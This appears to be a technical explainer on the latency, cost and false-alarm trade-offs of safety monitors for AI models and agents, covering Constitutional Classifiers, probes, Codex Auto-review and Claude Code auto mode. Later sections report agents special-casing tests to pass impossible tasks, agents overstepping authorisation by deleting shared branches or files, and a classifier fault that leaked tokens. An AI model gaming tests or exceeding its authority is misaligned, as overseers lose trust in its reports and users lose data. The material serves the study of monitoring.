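The chunked figures hold only if the model generates the next chunk while the monitor checks the previous one. If the model waited for each check, the ten checks in the example would add 3 seconds to the answer instead of 0.3.

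*SentGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks replies sentence by sentence, gives formulas for both cases. If T is the generation time, M the number of chunks, D the time per check and g the time to generate one chunk, then

waiting for each check: T + M × D

checking during generation: T + (M − 1) × max(0, D − g) + D

The last D is the check of the final chunk, when there is nothing left to generate. An average reply in the tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing generation for every check would add 576 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, a chunk takes 200 milliseconds to generate, so overlapping checks add only the final 36 milliseconds. Above about 278 tokens per second, the checks fall behind generation. At 500 tokens per second, they add 276 milliseconds to a reply that takes 320 milliseconds to generate.

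Longer chunks need fewer checks but delay the first text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit uses 200-token chunks by default, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). At 50 tokens a second, a chunk of that size takes 4 seconds to generate, and the first text in the example would appear after 4.8 seconds.

Shorter chunks can require much more compute if the monitor reprocesses the reply so far at every check. With ten equal chunks, it would process 55 chunks' worth of text instead of 10. A prefix cache on the monitor's own server avoids this repetition, as long as the start of the monitor's prompt stays the same.

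Some monitors check every token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures whether they keep pace with the main model by dividing the monitor's time per decision by the main model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token is due, but if it is above 1, the text appears only as fast as the monitor can check it.

On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, the monitor in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes 23.7 milliseconds to check one new token in each of 64 replies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Predict, Don't React* generates a token every 9.8 milliseconds. If both figures held on one system, the monitor would slow the reply from 102 tokens a second to 42. A person reading along would hardly notice, but an agent that needs the finished reply would wait 2.4 times as long. The monitor would not slow down a larger model that takes 30 milliseconds per token. *HaloGuard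 2.0* does not use CUDA graphs, which would probably make the monitor faster.

Checking every token can also slow the main model. In tests reported in *ADTGuard* (2026), it increased the time for a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds (12.4%) and the time to first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time.

### Getting a verdict quickly

A monitor model usually generates text too, so a shorter verdict is faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured generation speeds on an NVIDIA B300 GPU and calculated that a 14-token verdict takes 26.8 milliseconds with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39 milliseconds with a 4-billion-parameter model. These figures leave out the time to process the conversation. The two are designing a chip to do this work faster, so they have an interest in making GPUs look slow.

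The monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) generates a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time processing the prompt. About 93% of that prompt is a fixed preamble, which the server can keep in its prefix cache. The target is to finish 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. *Protect* (2025) describes a monitor that outputs its verdict before its explanation. The median time to a verdict on a text is 65 milliseconds, and the gateway can act on it while the monitor is still writing the explanation for the log.

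A chunked reply needs several checks, so the monitor's tail latency matters more than its median latency. The same is true for agents that make many model calls.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of how a monitor's overhead can fall. They are meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version. Language models generated its training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

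The system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other processed the model's output as it streamed and estimated after each token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the server stopped the stream. Sharma and colleagues chose this design because holding the whole reply until it had been checked would have prevented streaming and delayed the first token.

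An early prototype gave strong protection but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Outside testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on attempts, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. One apparent success came from a deployment fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Operators should therefore test both that the classifier raises the right flags and that a flag stops the stream.

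For the improved version, the researchers added more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the model with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

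The 0.38% refusal figure is rough because it represents only 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. It also applies to classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Judging the request and the reply together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. Some replies are hard to judge without the request. For example, "yes, mix them" could refer to paint or to poison.

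The exchange classifier first checks the input alone, then processes the reply in small batches of tokens as the model generates it. Caching keeps it from reprocessing the conversation for each batch. In tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards, the rate of serious failures roughly halved, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000.

But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. It used a model the size of Claude Haiku to process both sides of every conversation, while the older pair had used a smaller model to check the output.

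### What a cascade saves

The researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front. This screening classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier, which makes the decision. If c₁ is the cost of screening an exchange, c₂ the cost of the main classifier and f the share of exchanges that the screen passes on, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

Every exchange incurs c₁, and a share f also incurs c₂. In the new system, the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. In units of c₂,

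C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

so the cascade costs 43% as much as running the main classifier on everything. Screening accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The total compute used for monitoring fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the main classifier's compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula gives.

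A cascade also makes false alarms in the screen much less harmful. When the screening classifier flags a harmless question about chemistry, the user may wait slightly longer but still gets an answer if the main classifier clears it. The screen can therefore use a low threshold for flagging, and it needs one because the main classifier never checks exchanges that the screen lets through. If the screen catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the main classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

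The main check delays only the few requests that screening sends to it. If screening is instant and the main check takes 0.3 seconds, sending it 10% of requests adds an average of 0.03 seconds per request, but 99th-percentile latency can rise by the full 0.3 seconds.

Screening made up 77% of the cost, so passing fewer exchanges to the next stage could have saved at most the remaining 23%. Any large saving had to come from making the screening itself cheaper.

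### Why a probe costs almost nothing

The new screen is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the main model's own activations. For each token, it computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where the a's are activations, and training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. The main model has to compute the activations anyway to generate its reply, and normally discards them afterwards. The only extra work is the weighted sum.

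Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to illustrate how much computation this takes. The model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so n is 188,416. One multiplication and one addition per activation make about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch.

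A single odd token shouldn't trigger an alarm, so the system smooths the scores with a moving average:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

The moving average needs only one stored number per conversation. In an earlier study of prompts, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used the highest value the average reached. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and all of them score 0 except ten in a row that score 1. The ordinary mean is 0.001, which no practical threshold would catch, but the moving average reaches 0.999.

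According to the same study, a probe on the prompt doesn't delay the first token, and a small separate classifier doesn't have to either if it runs in parallel. During the reply, a probe can produce its score while the model is choosing the next token, but a separate classifier always lags by at least the time of one pass through its own network.

Even a tiny calculation can slow a GPU if its steps have to run one at a time. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that is built into the main model and uses a moving average. The model processes prompt tokens in parallel, but a simple version of the average handles them one after another, so a 50,000-token prompt takes 50,000 tiny steps. Most of the monitor's overhead came from processing prompts. Its developers reduced the problem by rewriting the average as a matrix multiplication that covers a whole block of tokens at once.

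Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through another provider's API can't build one. A probe also depends on the model and data used to train it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, recommends probes because a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost. But in that work, probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. An operator whose agent works with 50,000-token prompts should test a probe at that length.

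### What the 40-fold saving compares

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges it combines both scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow run, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives a compute figure of 0.055 instead of 0.433, which is 7.9 times lower. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of about 8.

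| System | Computing for monitoring (two classifiers = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 40-fold saving is the drop from 150 to 3.5, which compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the one that uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the two classifiers Anthropic started with, the saving is about 29-fold. If those added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system should add about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

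The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%, but the two figures come from different models, constitutions and traffic. The 2026 paper's own version of the two-classifier system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the plain cascade did. It is probably better protected, but its failure rate is based on one serious failure in 198,000 attempts.

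A screen that uses almost no compute also makes the cascade's total compute more sensitive to f. If a news event doubled the share of suspicious-looking exchanges, the older cascade's compute would rise by 23%, while the new one's would double. An operator should therefore track f and keep spare capacity for the main classifier, or flagged users will wait in its queue.

### OpenAI's monitoring of every tool-using request

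Constitutional Classifiers check for dangerous knowledge in a conversation. An agent can also do harm by deleting files or sending private data to the wrong place, even when the user asked for something harmless. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in the *Safety overview* (2026) that it had added "misalignment monitoring" to all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost".

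According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor covers the whole conversation, including the agent's actions and reasoning. It is meant to catch an agent that exceeds the user's instructions, for example by sending out sensitive data without permission. Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's Responses API (OpenAI, *Using GPT-6*), so the monitor doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API.

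The monitor runs asynchronously alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't wait for a verdict before acting. If the monitor finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur first. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, adds that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

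The monitor also can't automatically stop every conversation. Some requests to the Responses API carry no lasting link to earlier ones, so the monitor can only send an alert about them. Even an alert that OpenAI registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so developers have to check their own records of what it did.

These documents give no figures for the computation required or for the time between an action and its verdict. That time largely determines what the monitor can prevent. Suppose a review takes 2 seconds. The agent that handles order 1182 finishes its task in 2.1 seconds, so a verdict on the order lookup would arrive after the refund. In a coding task that lasts an hour, the same monitor could stop almost everything that follows the first bad step. Asynchronous monitoring protects long tasks much better than short ones, unless the first bad step is irreversible.

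Users can notice this monitoring even though it doesn't delay each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, a user can sometimes review the agent's actions and let it continue, but a task that the monitor stops on the API can't resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that some chats on mobile devices can't resume either.

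For misuse in higher-risk areas, OpenAI uses a different placement that can hold back text before the user sees it. Classifiers track the model's activations while the reply streams. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the reply or resume it. Other replies appear without a pause. If 5.5% of replies triggered a 0.3-second check, the average added delay across all replies would be under 0.02 seconds.

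### Where to put checks for order 1182

The shop's agent needs monitor checks at different points for different steps. A 300-millisecond input check can run in parallel with the first model call without adding delay, because the call takes 600 milliseconds. The order lookup doesn't change any data, so the agent can run it once the input check has passed.

The refund moves money, so the agent program should wait for the monitor's verdict on that call. (Claude Code's action classifier, described in the next section, also checks certain actions before they run.) A 300-millisecond check raises the total time by 14%, from 2,110 to 2,410 milliseconds, which is half the increase from checking both tool calls. The added 300 milliseconds still exceeds the sample budget's 200-millisecond limit on tail latency if more than a few requests involve refunds. The operator could use a faster monitor, set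 a separate limit for refunds, or check only refunds above a certain amount.

The final answer is only a few sentences long, so the system can hold it for a single check without a long wait. If the shop runs its own model, a probe could screen answers as they stream and hold only the suspicious ones. A slower, more capable monitor can review a sample of conversations overnight. This review would come too late to stop a wrong refund, but the shop could correct the customer's account in the morning.

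## Limiting the damage from false alarms

A monitor that must approve every refund will sometimes stop a correct one. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. False alarms add up over a long task in the same way as slow calls. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and n independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996^n:

| Checks per task | Tasks with at least one false alarm |
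|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

A request like order 1182 needs two tool calls, so false alarms would rarely affect it. A coding agent that works overnight may need hundreds of checks. To keep 95% of 200-check tasks free of false alarms, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 3,900 harmless actions.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, as slow calls do, because an agent that runs the same unusual script 20 times may set off the monitor every time or never. Few monitors are accurate enough to avoid the problem, so an operator also has to run fewer checks and reduce the harm from each false alarm.

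### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier makes the decision instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script.
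2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast check outputs a single token, which blocks or allows the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the fast check flags the action, the classifier processes the same prompt again and reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so nearly the whole prompt comes from the prefix cache.
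5. If the reasoning check also flags the action, the agent receives a denial with the reason and can try something else.

The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the missing text can cause mistakes. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't tell whether that number is real. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

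### What the reasoning check gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets. The second consists of overeager actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised. In one incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

| Dataset | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
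|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in any cascade, the second check reviews only what the first one flagged, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

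The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose ten of every 100,000 checked actions are dangerous. The fast check alone would catch about nine of them and raise 8,500 false alarms. Both checks together would catch about eight and raise 400. Using both therefore lets about one more dangerous action through and prevents about 8,100 false alarms. Even then, 98% of the remaining denials are false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones.

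### Letting the agent try again

If every false alarm ended the session, 55% of the 200-check tasks would never finish. Claude Code instead returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry, which is why Anthropic calls false positives "survivable".

After three denials in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. In non-interactive mode there is nobody to ask, so the program ends. At a 0.4% false positive rate, false alarms alone would add up to 20 after about 5,000 checks, so a fixed total will stop even a well-behaved agent if the session is long enough.

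OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer with a different limit. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Old denials drop out of the count, so a few scattered false alarms don't add up over a long turn. Codex also treats a timeout differently from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks.

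*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how reviewing fewer actions can reduce denials. Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where actions need no review. The reviewer judged the other 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At the same denial rate, reviewing all 10,000 actions would have produced about 97 denials.

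Recovery also greatly reduces how often long tasks need a person. If an agent could continue after four of every seven false alarms, 29% of the 200-check tasks would need a person, compared with 55% if it always had to stop.

### Results from August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

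The main evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. They also became less careful, refusing about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

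The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own code is at risk. More importantly for false alarms, the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

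In a separate two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

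The announcement doesn't give a new false positive rate. The closest figure is from the company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from false alarms. If each session had 26 checks, the earlier false positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to cause a false alarm in about 10% of sessions.

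### Blocking, delaying or switching models

Companies also run monitors on users' requests to a model. When a monitor flags a request, the company can refuse to answer, hold the answer for another check, or pass the request to a less capable model.

| Response | Example | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Suspected attempts to extract Claude Opus 5.5's internal reasoning | No answer |
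| Delay | Some cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6 | The same answer, but later, if the second check clears it |
| Switch | Cybersecurity requests that Anthropic flags on Opus 5.5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, which may be worse |

According to OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.6, the user sees a notice while the additional safety checks delay the response. In Codex, a user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently.

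If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account to the affected models, whatever the subject. A security engineer could then wait longer even for help with a spreadsheet.

When a false alarm switches a conversation to a less capable model, the harm can last for the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, but the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Anthropic's checks also cover files, search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

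Programs that use Anthropic's API don't get a replacement model unless their developers have set one up. Without one, a flagged request returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and only a separate "stop reason" indicates the refusal. A dashboard that counts status codes would therefore record the request as successful. Anthropic may also charge for the refusal, even if it arrives before any output.

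Of the three, a short delay usually does the least harm, because the answer stays the same. Switching to the weaker model may be acceptable for a single question it can handle. It is riskier in the middle of a long coding task, where later work builds on the weaker model's mistakes. Blocking an agent's action and giving a reason often works well, because the agent can choose another action.

### When GPT-5.3-Codex users got GPT-5.2

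In February 2026, some users asked for GPT-5.3-Codex and got answers from the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI had just released the newer model, its most capable for cybersecurity at the time, with classifiers to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned on 5 February that these safeguards could affect legitimate security work while the company calibrated them.

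One user described the change in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. On the afternoon of 12 February, Codex suddenly became much slower and seemed to behave differently. The user turned on detailed logs and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the field for the answering model's name. The user had already completed OpenAI's verification for cybersecurity work.

A commenter on usefulposter's Hacker News post blamed the mistaken flags on a bug that OpenAI seemed to have fixed, but this is only a user's account, and it is unclear how many people the bug affected. By late April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and repeated flags could lead it to reroute all of an account's requests, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

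An unannounced switch also spoils quality measurements, because some of the results come from a different model than the one under test. Suppose the newer model solves 80% of test tasks and the older one 60%. If a classifier reroutes a tenth of the tasks to the older model, the measured score is 78%. The error is larger for the kinds of task the classifier flags most often. If all the rerouted tasks concern security and make up half of the security tasks, the security score drops from 80% to 70%. An engineer could easily conclude that the newer model is weak at security.

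The timing of the switch can also mislead. If the engineer had installed a new tracing tool on the afternoon of 12 February, the slower answers would have looked like overhead from the tool.

Benchmark researchers take care to prevent smaller changes than this. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, kept Claude Code at one fixed version and recorded an exception for one new model that needed a later version. It also excluded requests that had failed before the model could give a usable response, so that these wouldn't count as the model's failures.

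An operator should store the model name from every response and compare it with the model requested. Deleting the rerouted tasks from the results would leave too few tasks about security, so it is better to report one score for the service as users received it and another for the tasks that the intended model answered, broken down by type of task.

### The Codex rollback and shadow runs

A change to a monitor's prompt can also cause trouble for everyone who uses the monitor. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program with new instructions for Auto-review. It reversed the change four days later in version 0.144.2. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the release note, which gives the reason as "a prompting regression", meaning that the new prompt had made something worse.

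OpenAI's note doesn't specify what got worse. Vaughan writes that the reviewer mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft, but the note doesn't confirm this.

A shadow run, like the one Anthropic used for its probe, can find many such faults before users do, because the old version of the monitor keeps deciding while the new one only records its verdicts. For a reviewer like the one in Codex, the shadow run should include the whole new configuration. OpenAI restored the old policy, request format and tool behaviour together, so testing only the prompt's wording might have missed the fault.

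Reviewers only need to examine the actions on which the two versions disagree. If, in 10,000 checks, the old version alone blocks 10 actions and the new version alone blocks 30, they have 40 actions to judge. If all 40 are harmless, the new version has raised the false positive rate by 0.2 percentage points, a large increase for a monitor that started at 0.4%. A severe fault shows up much sooner, because a new version that wrongly blocked 4% of harmless actions would produce about 40 false alarms in the first thousand checks instead of four.

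The reviewers' judgement matters because past approvals are a poor guide to which actions were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on recorded actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of those that needed review. But users who approve nearly everything will have approved some dangerous actions. If Auto-review correctly blocks one of these, a test based on past approvals counts the block as a false alarm.

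A shadow run also can't show how an agent reacts to a denial, because the old version lets the action through. The agent might find another way, or it might repeat the same action until it reaches the limit on denials. To find out, the operator has to let the new version make real decisions, first in test sessions and then for a small group of users.

Live traffic also contains too few dangerous actions to measure how often the monitor misses them. If one in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the example above would include about one. The operator should therefore also run both versions on a fixed set of known dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure misses, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions among them. The operator should compare the two versions case by case, since a better average can hide new misses, as it did in the Apollo pilot.

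### Why the labs accept false alarms

OpenAI's main reason is that the same request can serve defence or attack. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair them or exploit them, and it's often impossible to tell which from the words alone. A classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which it has tightened to match the models' greater capabilities. Both companies offer verified security professionals less restricted access.

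For coding agents, the labs argue that the realistic alternatives to automated monitoring are worse. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

The same argument is also a reason to limit a monitor's false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, or write rules so broad that they allow almost any command. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that this happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. Sottiaux doesn't say why those users had chosen that mode.

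How much a false alarm costs depends heavily on what happens after the flag. If a false alarm costs c minutes of work and a missed dangerous action costs h minutes, blocking is worthwhile when the share of blocked actions that are really dangerous exceeds

c / (c + h)

Suppose a missed action destroys eight hours (480 minutes) of work. If a false alarm only means a one-minute retry, blocking saves time overall as long as more than one denial in 481 is correct. In the earlier example with both checks, about one in 49 was correct, so the monitor is clearly worth having. If each false alarm instead ended the task and wasted four hours, more than a third of denials would have to be correct, and the same monitor would do more harm than good.

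## Testing whether the monitored model behaves differently

A monitor that never blocks anything can still change what a language model does, but only if some trace of the monitoring reaches the model. The prompt may mention the monitoring, a monitor's warning or denial may appear in the conversation, or the developer may use the monitor's verdicts in training. A monitor that only reads a copy of the logs leaves no such trace, although if it shares a GPU with the model, its load can occasionally change an answer by changing the batch size. A model may also have learned in training that providers monitor their traffic, but turning an operator's own monitor on or off doesn't change that.

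### What a notice of recording did to coding agents

The clearest evidence comes from coding tasks that no honest program can pass. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer. The agent could pass only by cheating, and it always did so with a special case, extra code that gives the wrong answer just for the input in that test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the system prompt and ran the same tasks again, along with 30 solvable ones:

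| Added sentence | Impossible tasks with cheating (of 60) | Solvable tasks passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 28 |

When Ghosh repeated the comparison, Sonnet cheated on 24 tasks without the recording notice and again on 6 with it. But the most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the notices may have worked by reminding the model of a rule rather than by making detection seem likely. Ghosh's data don't show which explanation is correct.

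To test whether the agent would hide its cheating, Ghosh also gave it, alongside the recording notice, a second command line that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. The agent used this tool in 7 of 60 tasks, for scratch work, and for none of its four cheats. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a full return to the original level of cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that large.

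Other models respond very differently. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Half the prompts warned that a human auditor would review every file change. Each model ran 60 times with the notice and 60 times without it:

| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
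| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The preregistered main analysis covered five of these models, excluding Kimi and Gemini. In it, the odds of cheating were 40% lower with the notice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, although it had cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks. This may be because Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, while Ghosh's setup allowed changes to the tests. When Ozer and Nti also told the agents that the specification takes priority over a faulty test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across all seven models.

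In both experiments, a clear rule had more effect than a notice that the model was being observed. An operator who worries that an agent will take shortcuts should first tell the agent what to do when it can't finish the task properly. The shop, for example, could tell its agent to explain the problem to the customer when the refund policy doesn't cover a request.

Telling agents that they are monitored can also increase behaviour that the operator has forbidden. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into 420 teams and told them not to discuss their tasks in the team chat. Half the teams were also told that a human auditor would review the chat. The researchers expected fewer forbidden posts in those teams, but 40 of their 630 agents posted, compared with 20 of 630 in the other teams. Most posts pointed out the faulty test,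 and some were addressed to the team lead, so the notice may have made the chat look like a way to reach a person. Some operators would welcome such reports. Cheating was also 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the monitored teams, but the researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test.

### A test and a monitored service are different situations

A larger body of research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This is easy to confuse with awareness of monitoring. The customer and the refund may be invented in a test, but in a monitored service they are real and somebody keeps a record. A model could respond to one situation and not the other.

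Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they added that the situation was real. Since both additions had nearly the same effect, the drop can't be a response to testing alone.

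The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented the same requests as part of a safety evaluation, as live user messages or without context. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59% of the time in the evaluation, 55% in live use and 48% without context. Three other models refused less often in the evaluation than in live use, by 9 to 20 percentage points. The study is a pilot with only 20 requests, and most of the differences between model families disappeared when a second automated grader judged the answers.

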